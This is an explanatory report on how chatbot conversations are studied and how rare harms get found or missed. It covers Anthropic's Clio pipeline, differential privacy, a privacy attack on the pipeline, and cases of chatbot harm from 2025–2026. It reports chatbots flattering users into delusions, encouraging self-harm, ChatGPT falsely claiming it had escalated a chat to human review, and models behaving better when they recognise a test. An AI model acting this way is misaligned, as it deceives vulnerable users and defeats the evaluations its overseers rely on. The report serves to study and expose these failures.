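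Panels are still poorly suited to studying rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously worsens delusions in one user out of 10,000. About seven of the 65,689 adults in the Rutgers figures would be affected, too few to establish a pattern. A company with a billion users would have 100,000 cases and could search its logs for them.

People who join a panel may also be unusually relaxed about privacy. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents were unwilling to let a chatbot see their search history, email or device, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. A panel probably includes few people with such views, so it may underrepresent users who confide little in chatbots, or those who confide a lot and want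 nobody to know.

### Who has to ask an ethics board

The survey by Tran and colleagues went through IRB review at their university, although they asked only about attitudes and hypothetical situations and read nobody's chats. Tannenbaum read real chats without such a review for *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), a study of how often chatbots persuade people to buy things. He founded Aiso, a Tel Aviv company that helps brands appear in chatbots' answers, and he used 317 records from its database of "licensed, consent-based and de-identified" conversations.

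An AI assistant selected 67 shopping episodes from those records. In 52 of them, the chatbot suggested products, services or places to buy them, but no user reported a purchase, so the study could not measure persuasion. The sample also did not represent shopping in general well, since 50 of the 67 episodes were about hotels, travel or leisure. Tannenbaum wrote, "No institutional ethics approval or exemption is claimed here." He added that he had not independently checked how each record was originally collected.

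A professor at an American university would normally have had to ask an IRB to clear this study, though approval might well have come quickly. Tannenbaum did not have to ask, because the requirement depends on the researcher's employer rather than the data.

Companies can choose to follow the stricter practice. Microsoft's own IRB approved *Working with AI* (2025), a study of 200,000 chats with the company's Copilot chatbot. Microsoft published statistics about occupations and work tasks but withheld the conversations, citing legal and privacy obligations.

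### Shared chats on the open web

ChatGPT and several other chatbots let users create a web link to a conversation, usually to show it to a friend or colleague. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was listing some of the linked pages in its search results. According to Tran and colleagues, users had inadvertently shared chats that included passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. An earlier collection of shared chats, ShareGPT, had been withdrawn because it contained Social Security numbers and other personal information.

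Researchers have continued to gather such links. *ShareChat* (2025) presents a dataset of shared conversations from several chatbots. *sharetrawl*, which builds on it, held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms by September 2026 and grows every week. Its maintainers say that other public datasets lag behind current use by six to twelve months and often remove harmful replies. *sharetrawl* is therefore useful for checking how current models misbehave.

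Shared chats have another advantage over WildChat, because users who don't expect researchers to read their chats have no reason to perform for them. But users share only a small and unusual part of what they write. They are more likely to share a funny or impressive answer than a conversation about suicide, so a collection of shared links can't show how common any problem is.

These users agreed to create a link, which is much less than agreeing to take part in research. An IRB could still treat the pages as publicly available information and exempt the study. Consent seems to matter more to users than it does under this rule. Tran and colleagues showed each respondent 30 short descriptions of someone receiving the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. Asking for consent in advance, making the chats anonymous and removing personal details made the sharing more acceptable. Neither the type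 of recipient (a hospital, a university researcher or a technology company) nor the purpose of the sharing had a detectable effect.

### Simulated users

Researchers can avoid privacy problems by having an AI model play the user. For example, to test how a chatbot treats a lonely person, they can tell a model to act as someone who has just moved to a new city and let it talk to the chatbot for 50 exchanges. They can then repeat this a thousand times with small changes. No real person is involved, so an IRB has nothing to review. The method also works on a new model before its release, when no real chats exist.

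The Center for Humane Technology points out that nobody knows whether the simulated users behave like real ones. Checking would require a large set of real conversations, which researchers lack. They can compare simulations with WildChat, but a simulated user who resembles the many fiction writers in that dataset might be nothing like a person in crisis. Rare or gradual behavior, such as mentioning a symptom once and returning to it three weeks later, is the hardest to check.

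The center notes that leading models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behavior to do better, so a good score with simulated users may not predict how a model treats the public. Logs of real use avoid this problem because they record conversations outside tests.

### The AI Observatory

In 2026, researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions built the AI Observatory by combining seven datasets of real chats that outsiders already had and whose users had consented. It contains 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anka Reuel, who co-led the project, said of the companies' reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

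The Observatory found that people used models differently, even models from the same company, and that company reports tended to miss these differences. Scott writes in *AI Observatory* that these reports often exclude nearly half of real conversations, which skews the data toward favorable outcomes. A company may have a good reason to leave chats out, such as privacy, but readers can't tell what the missing chats would have shown.

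The researchers had no company logs, so they could estimate the excluded share only from the conversations they had collected. The true share on ChatGPT or Claude may be higher or lower. The collection also averages only about 470 conversations per model and five per person. Google's report used about 600 times as many conversations. The Observatory can therefore suggest that company reports are incomplete, but it cannot provide reliable replacement figures for each product.

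### Why children are nearly absent

Chu and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Hardly any of these teenagers' chats are available for research. The Rutgers figures cover only adults. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M may include some children, but researchers cannot reliably identify them because visitors needed no account. Published company studies have the same gap. According to the newsletter AI Humanist, OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use excluded users under 18.

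Recruiting teenagers is possible but slow. Federal rules generally require a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and teenagers who tell a chatbot things they hide from their parents are unlikely to ask for that permission. Researchers can have a model play a 14-year-old instead, but they have almost no chats from real 14-year-olds to compare with the result.

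## How companies analyze millions of chats without reading them, 2024–2026

Chatbot companies hold the long, private and distressed conversations that outside researchers struggle to collect, but their staff can't read millions of them. At one minute each, 100,000 chats would take one person about ten months of full-time work. Reading them would also reveal users' secrets to employees and expose employees to disturbing material. Several companies now have AI models process the chats instead. The best-documented system is Anthropic Insights, which Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, when it was called Clio.

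### One conversation's path through Anthropic Insights

Suppose a woman tells Claude that her brother Marek lost his job at the paper mill in Harlow Falls and told her last night that he doesn't want to be alive. She asks what to say to him. Claude suggests some wording and gives her a crisis line number, and the conversation ends after five exchanges.

The tool first extracts attributes of the chat, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary software counts the exchanges, and a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) answers a fixed set of questions, such as what the user wanted, which language she used and how concerning the chat is on a scale of 1 to 5. The model is instructed to leave out names and places and to summarize the request in at most two sentences. For this chat, it might write that the user wanted advice on supporting a relative who had expressed suicidal thoughts after losing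 a job. The concern score would probably be 4, because the instructions give potential self-harm as an example of that level.

Another model converts the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into k groups, where k can be in the thousands. It starts with k centers, assigns each list to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The woman's chat would end up near others about relatives in crisis, even if those users chose different words. Anthropic keeps k secret because people who coordinate abuse across many accounts could use it to work out how to avoid detection.

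A larger model then writes a two-sentence description and a short title for each group. It is given 50 summaries drawn at random from the group and 50 from just outside it, so that the description reflects what sets the group apart. A title might be "Advise on supporting a relative with suicidal thoughts".

Thousands of titles are too many to browse easily, so the model also organizes the groups into a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each group to the category that fits best and renames the categories to match their contents. Analysts can explore the result as a map or a tree and color it by language or concern score. The woman's chat adds one to its group's count.

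Anthropic relies on four privacy layers to keep Marek out of what analysts see:

1. The model that summarizes the chat should drop his name and the mill.
2. The tool discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
3. The model that describes the groups has its own instruction to omit private information.
4. An AI auditor rates each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the tool removes those rated 1 or 2. A 3 means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

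The auditor rates how identifiable someone is, not how sensitive the subject is. One example in its instructions gives a 5 to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts.

### Accuracy, privacy and cost

To test the tool's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 fictional chats in 15 languages across 20 known categories. The tool put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%, a drop they attributed partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material. Claude both wrote and sorted the chats, so the test may have been easier than sorting real people's messages. Human reviewers also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most mistakes involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some out.

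In the privacy test, the AI auditor rated 5,000 real conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor had scored 98% on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details. But the auditor and the summarizer belong to the same model family, so they may overlook the same private information.

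Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the first step. At that rate, analyzing a million would have cost less than $500, which many university researchers could afford if they had the chats.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which includes guidance for the outside teams in a 2026 pilot, warns against reading too much into the results. The published accuracy figures apply only to sorting by topic, since the 2024 tests did not cover questions about Claude's behavior or users' emotions. If a question asks what went wrong in each chat and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Group titles also tend to exaggerate, partly because the instructions favor names that clearly describe harm, so simple agreement with a user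 may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same chats produce different groups.

For these reasons, Anthropic advises researchers to use multiple-choice questions rather than the groups to measure how common a harm is. Those questions also depend on careful wording, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that wording errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying chats. This is a serious limitation for the professor who wants to know how a chatbot treats suicidal users, because her question is about behavior and emotion, and she couldn't open any chats to check the answer.

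### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic runs the tool in two modes, one for research and one for safety. In research runs, all four privacy layers apply and employees have no access to the raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Safety runs have no aggregation thresholds or auditor, and their results can be linked to individual accounts. Anthropic limits access to those results to a small number of authorized staff, some of whom may also read conversations that its systems have flagged for breaking its rules.

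In a research run, an analyst would learn that some people had asked how to help a suicidal relative. In a safety run, an authorized employee could trace the woman's chat to her account, even if no other chat resembled it. The employee could also check whether a suspicious group of chats is real and whether it came from one person or a hundred. An outside researcher who receives only research results can't check either of these things.

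Tamkin and colleagues report three uses of the safety version. The first is finding abuse that can't be seen in any single chat. The tool showed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the chats broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinating to produce spam, and removed them. Staff also removed a network that used one complex prompt to get sexual roleplay, and accounts reselling access to Claude.

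Anthropic also uses the tool when unexpected problems seem more likely. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff used the tool to look for problems that pre-release tests had missed. Before the US elections that November, a model picked out chats about American politics, and staff reviewed the resulting groups of chats. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

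The third use is checking the software that flags harmful chats. Tamkin and colleagues took a sample of 500,000 conversations and compared how often the software flagged each group of chats with how concerning Claude rated that group. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements revealed errors. The software wrongly flagged job seekers' résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. It often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked for a translation. An outsider couldn't run this check even with a copy of the chats, because it also requires the company's record of what it flagged.

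These examples mostly involve people misusing Claude, while the concern in the woman's chat is whether Claude's advice was good. Anthropic has also studied harm to users, including in its 2026 research on whether Claude weakens people's judgment.

### Why rare harms slip through

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't establish what users intended or what they did after the chat, and that it can't prove a harm is absent. They also write that it is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns".

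If Claude reinforces a delusion in one chat out of 100,000, a run on a million chats would include about ten such cases. The algorithm assigns every chat to the nearest group, so a chat about a user's imaginary breakthrough in physics might join ordinary physics questions. If that group has 1,000 members, the model that describes it receives only 50 of them, so the chat has a 5% chance of being included. If the ten cases did form their own group, a research run would probably discard that group as too small.

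A company can get around this by screening first, as Anthropic did with the election chats. About 1,000 of 100 million conversations would be delusional, and checking all 100 million with a small model would cost roughly $45,000 at the 2024 price of the tool's first step. But if the model wrongly flagged one harmless chat in a thousand, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms. Someone would have to read some of the flagged chats to estimate how many were actually delusional, and only the company's staff can do that. Screening also requires knowing what to look for, but Anthropic built the tool to find problems nobody had anticipated.

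Harm that develops slowly is also hard to see, because Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, so researchers can't follow the same users from month to month.

### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Anthropic's privacy layers are heuristic, meaning they usually work but nobody can prove they always will. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) also describes several other companies' systems as heuristic. Microsoft's system for health chats also removes identifying details, then summarizes and groups the chats. OpenAI sorts filtered chats into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Fixed categories are less likely to expose personal details, but they can't reveal uses that nobody thought to list.

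The main formal alternative is differential privacy, which Facebook used for its link data in 2020. It requires that the published results be almost equally likely whether or not any one conversation is in the data. The formal definition is:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the analysis, which includes random noise. The datasets x and x′ are identical except that one contains an extra conversation, and E is any set of possible results. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much the extra conversation can change the odds of getting a result in E, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) allows for a tiny chance that this limit fails.

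Suppose δ is zero and there is a 1% chance that the published results mention a paper mill when the woman's chat is not in the data. Including her chat can raise that chance to at most 1.04% if ε is 0.04, or 2.7% if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Stronger privacy requires more noise, which makes small counts unreliable, as it did in Facebook's data. With the standard method for protecting a single count, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 divided by ε, or about 35 conversations when ε is 0.04.

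*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to chats. The system, built at Google, adds noise when it finds the centers of the groups and when it counts their members. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if a model ignores its instructions, whereas Anthropic's tool depends on models following theirs.

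Liu and colleagues tested Urania on the public LMSYS chats. They compared it with a simplified, non-private copy of Anthropic's system and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. Urania's total ε is the sum of the privacy budgets for all its steps.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
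| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but this is weak evidence of quality, since both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when scored separately. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. Small topics are the most likely to disappear, because differential privacy is designed to hide anything that depends on a few conversations.

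The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. If the woman had 20 chats about her brother, the effective ε for all of them together could be 20 times as large.

Later systems recover more information. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions an analyst wants to answer, sorts each chat into matching categories and releases a table of artificial records with similar statistics. At an ε of 1, this table gave the right answer to 63% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 6% for Urania's output. The test favored SHIP because SHIP is designed for such questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. SHIP did poorly at tracing topic changes in long conversations, so it might also miss a chat that starts with homework and ends in a crisis.

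Google has used Urania on real users' chats. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations involving its image generator with a total ε of at most 0.04, far stricter than any setting in the table. The researchers published roughly 800 groups, on subjects such as floor plans and product photos, and left out any with fewer than 50 conversations. The noise made precise comparisons of users' wording impossible. The study is good evidence that a company can describe common uses of its chatbot with very strong privacy, but the researchers didn't look for rare uses.

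### The CLIOPATRA attack

In 2026, Annamalai and colleagues tested whether the layers in Anthropic's design could withstand an attack. They built a local copy of the tool and ran it on real WildChat conversations and synthetic medical chats, which served as the targets. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the person's disease from the published group descriptions. The attack recovered the disease from up to 65% of the target chats, and its answers were almost always right. A model given only those three facts guessed correctly 22% of the time.

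The 65% figure comes from a copy that ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the tool's instructions, the attack confidently recovered the disease in 17% of cases. Those runs contained about 1,000 chats, and larger runs were safer. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, the rate with Claude models fell from 26% at 1,000 chats to 2% at 100,000. Anthropic's own studies typically use 250,000 or more, so the risk to any one user is probably even lower. But the attack was correct whenever it gave an answer, and a 2% leak would be a serious breach for the people affected.

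Across all the models tested, the AI auditor flagged none of the 163 group descriptions that revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common facts.

Kairouz works at Google and co-wrote both Urania and SHIP, so the team was not neutral about the alternatives. Urania did better in their test. At an ε of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, but at an ε of 50 they were always right with Qwen.

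Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether the attack was feasible. Anthropic said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and limits on access to the tool. In August 2026, it published a fuller answer in its appendix. The attack requires adding conversations to the data, which Anthropic considers possible but "extremely difficult in practice". An outsider wouldn't know when chats were being sampled for a study or what question the study addressed, and the added chats would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume, then pass automated and human review.

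Anthropic had also given privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results of its pilot. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project. Annamalai and colleagues replied that this audit didn't test their attack, because the specialists worked only from finished results. Annamalai and colleagues also argued that sharing results with more outsiders gives attackers more to gain, and that a researcher or an acquaintance might know a study's design in advance.

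Anthropic is probably right that few people could carry out the attack today, but its argument assumes the attack will stay difficult. Differential privacy doesn't depend on that assumption. After the audit, Anthropic decided to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group in future studies. That should make users harder to identify, but it will also remove more of the small groups in which a rare harm might appear. Anthropic's safety staff can still see those groups because their version of the tool has no minimum.

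## Who noticed chatbot harms first, 2025–2026

Companies do not always look for harms they could find in their logs. OpenAI held ChatGPT's conversation records throughout 2025, yet in three well-known cases that year the public warning came from users or their families. In October, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental health crisis, which nobody outside the company could have produced.

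### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some staff who tried the model by hand before the launch said it felt "slightly off", though they did not specifically name sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who received the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reaction over its testers' unease, and later called that decision wrong.

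OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The same kind of rating then helped the update pass its A/B test.

Users complained publicly within days of the update. The rollback followed widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and knew by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, April 28. Outsiders can't tell whether the logs or the complaints alerted OpenAI. In this case, the public could notice the problem without the logs, because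 the update affected everyone's replies at once and people could compare screenshots.

The programmer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". In its fuller account on May 2, OpenAI still gave no estimate of how many conversations had gone wrong.

### Users drawn into delusions

A delusion that builds in one person's private chats is much harder for the public to spot. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, according to a summary of early cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. The exchange ran to over a million words and 300 hours. He broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

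Brooks repeatedly told OpenAI's support staff about the harm and sent them excerpts. Their replies were mostly generic and included advice on personalization settings, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. OpenAI had the full log and his complaints. The public learned what the log contained in August, when two New York Times journalists published an analysis of the transcript, summarized in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025).

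Other cases became known only after someone had died. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. On April 25, 2025, he told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke police into shooting him. Its first replies appeared to encourage his anger, but later ones urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed him that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

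People outside the companies had to count news stories and personal accounts to find out how common such cases were. On October 19, Nolan cited an estimate of at least 17 reported cases across all chatbots.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024. Over the following months he came to confide in it, and in April 2025 he died by suicide. His family looked for his conversations with ChatGPT and quoted parts of them in court filings after suing OpenAI that August.

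According to the Center for Humane Technology, the filings describe a chatbot that mentioned suicide six times more often than Adam did and discouraged him from talking to his family. The center advised the family's lawyers, and the filings contain passages that one side selected. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death.

OpenAI held the conversations while Adam was alive. The public saw parts of them four months after his death because his family found them and chose to publish them. Another family might not have looked, or might have kept them private. Researchers who rely on data donation would have missed this case, since Adam could not donate his chats and his parents didn't know what was in them.

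### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI published its first figures on these problems on October 27, 2025, six months after the GPT-4o update. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of each problem in a given week. The last column multiplies those shares by the 800 million weekly users that CEO Sam Altman had claimed earlier that month.

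| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes the disclosure as the first of its kind that its reporter knew of from an AI company of that size. Eight days earlier, the best public count of delusion cases was 17. OpenAI counted possible signs of a crisis whatever the cause, so its figure measures something different, and some of these users would have been ill without chatbots. But only OpenAI could have established that hundreds of thousands of users might need help.

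The estimates are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged. If its software wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The software may also have missed people who described their symptoms indirectly. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

When OpenAI published the estimates, it also said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. In a test of more than 1,000 hard cases, the new version behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous one. OpenAI had chosen cases likely to make its models fail, so the 27% doesn't describe ordinary use. Still, the public learned of that result only when OpenAI had a better one to report. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu discusses the figures alongside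 a remark by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that companies tend to publish what reflects well on them.

OpenAI may not have had the numbers much earlier. It had long tested its models' replies about suicide, but its tests for emotional reliance and for delusions, psychosis and mania were new that October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. But the logs from April and May could have supplied estimates as soon as someone decided to make them.

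### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more detailed study of its own chatbot. The researchers used Clio, a tool now called Anthropic Insights, to analyze 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They wanted to know how often Claude might weaken people's control over their own lives, which they called "disempowerment".

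By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

- Reality distortion: Claude could lead the user to false beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
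- Value judgment distortion: the user lets Claude decide what is right or who is a good person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote.

An AI model rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential was the kind most often rated severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The other two were each rated severe in more than one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

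The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent messages Claude drafted and regretted it. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following Claude's advice won't return to the same chat to say so.

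Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether the problem was growing by using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The increase coincided roughly with the release of two new Claude models. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations with the data they had.

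Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This was true even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. The finding helps explain why OpenAI's A/B test failed in April 2025. People may be happy with a chatbot that is misleading them, so a company that relies on ratings can mistake a harm for an improvement.

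In accuracy checks, the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The software that first screened the conversations also discarded about a tenth of the relevant ones.

The study's main weakness is that it analyzed each conversation separately, which the researchers attributed to privacy restrictions. Brooks's spiral took place largely in one very long conversation, so this method might have caught a similar case on Claude. It would have been less suited to a case like Adam Raine's, in which a chatbot he used for homework became his confidant over several months.

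### What complete transcripts revealed

Outsiders have studied far fewer people, but in much greater depth. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, got the full transcript from Brooks and published his analysis in October 2025. He ran the transcript through software that OpenAI had developed with MIT to detect unhealthy patterns in chats. More than 85% of the ChatGPT messages he tested showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to Futurism. Adler concluded that OpenAI could have detected the problem at the time but had not connected its detection software to any process that would make staff respond.

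Adler also found that when Brooks realized what was happening, ChatGPT falsely told him several times that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI for urgent human review. Neither company's published categories would have revealed this. Adler found the messages so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability, and the company confirmed that it had not. The false reassurance might have stopped a user from seeking help elsewhere. An analyst could easily search millions of logs for such claims, but only after learning that chatbots make them.

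OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress.

A university team took the same approach to the chats of 19 people. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from users who said a chatbot had harmed them, or from those users' relatives. Some of the logs came through an IRB-approved survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers read samples of every log, listed 28 behaviors and had an AI model check each message for those behaviors.

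The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, it was 7.4 times as likely to do the same in its next few messages, and conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. It also sometimes encouraged violence against others, but the paper gives the rate as 33% in one place and 17% in another.

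These percentages describe 19 people whom the researchers included because something had gone wrong, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Without similar logs from unharmed users, the study can't establish which behaviors cause delusions. For example, romance may prolong conversations, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to become attached. The sample also excludes anyone a chatbot helped. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, mentions a study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed volunteered that the chatbot had prevented them from attempting suicide.

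Unlike Anthropic's researchers, the team could read the chats and check the AI model's labels. Of the 133 messages the model had labeled as violent thoughts, only 82 were labeled correctly. It was more accurate on suicidal thoughts, where 69 of 81 labels were correct. Companies' estimates of rare harms also depend on AI labels, and an error of that size would change them considerably.

In August 2026, a team with many of the same members used chats from 18 of these users to test newer models in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The team used 589 excerpts, most of them about 20 messages long, each ending with a message from the user. Each model wrote the next reply, and another AI model scored it. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o on the same excerpts. But progress was uneven, with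 Claude Opus 4.7 expressing attachment to the user or claiming to be sentient roughly twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The length of the conversation also mattered. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tests its models only on short conversations would underestimate this risk. The researchers published the short excerpts so others could use the test. They withheld the longer ones because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details, so other researchers can't easily check the result on length.

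Doctors have evidence that is missing from both the logs and the donors' transcripts. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a patient whose delusions cleared up with medication and who later went back to ChatGPT. It covers her diagnosis, her prescriptions and her lack of sleep before a later episode, all of which could matter more than anything the chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health.

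### How many chats it takes to find a rare harm

The number of chats available to researchers limits how rare a harm they can find. The AI Observatory, the academic collection built from seven existing datasets, has 24,521 conversations. If a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, a random sample of n conversations will contain n × p cases on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ.

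| How often the harm occurs | Expected cases in 24,521 conversations | Chance of finding none in 24,521 | Expected cases in 1.5 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | almost zero | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | 9% | 150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 15 |

The Observatory could therefore detect a harm as common as one in 1,000 conversations, but could only roughly estimate its rate. Because of chance, its count would usually fall between 15 and 35, while a company with 1.5 million conversations would usually count between about 1,420 and 1,580. The difference matters even more for detecting a change. If a harm doubled from one to two in 10,000 conversations, the Observatory's expected count would rise from 2.5 to 5, which could easily be chance. The company's expected count would rise from 150 to 300, which is too large an increase to be chance.

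These calculations assume that the sample is random, which the Observatory's is not, and that the software makes no mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations while looking for a harm that occurs in one in 10,000. The Observatory's researchers would have about 25 false alarms and two or three real cases, and could read them all in a day. Anthropic would have about 1,500 false alarms and 150 real cases, and in a research run its analysts couldn't open any of them. A small collection that people can read may be better for working out what a harm looks like, though it is far too small to measure how common the harm is.

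### Harms that nobody was counting

Unlike outsiders, companies can also change their models in response to what they find. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update four days after starting the rollout, and it could measure whether its October changes improved replies to real users. Adler and the university researchers had to publish their findings and hope that companies would respond. But a company measures only the harms it chooses to look for, and in early 2025 OpenAI's launch tests covered suicide but not sycophancy or delusions.

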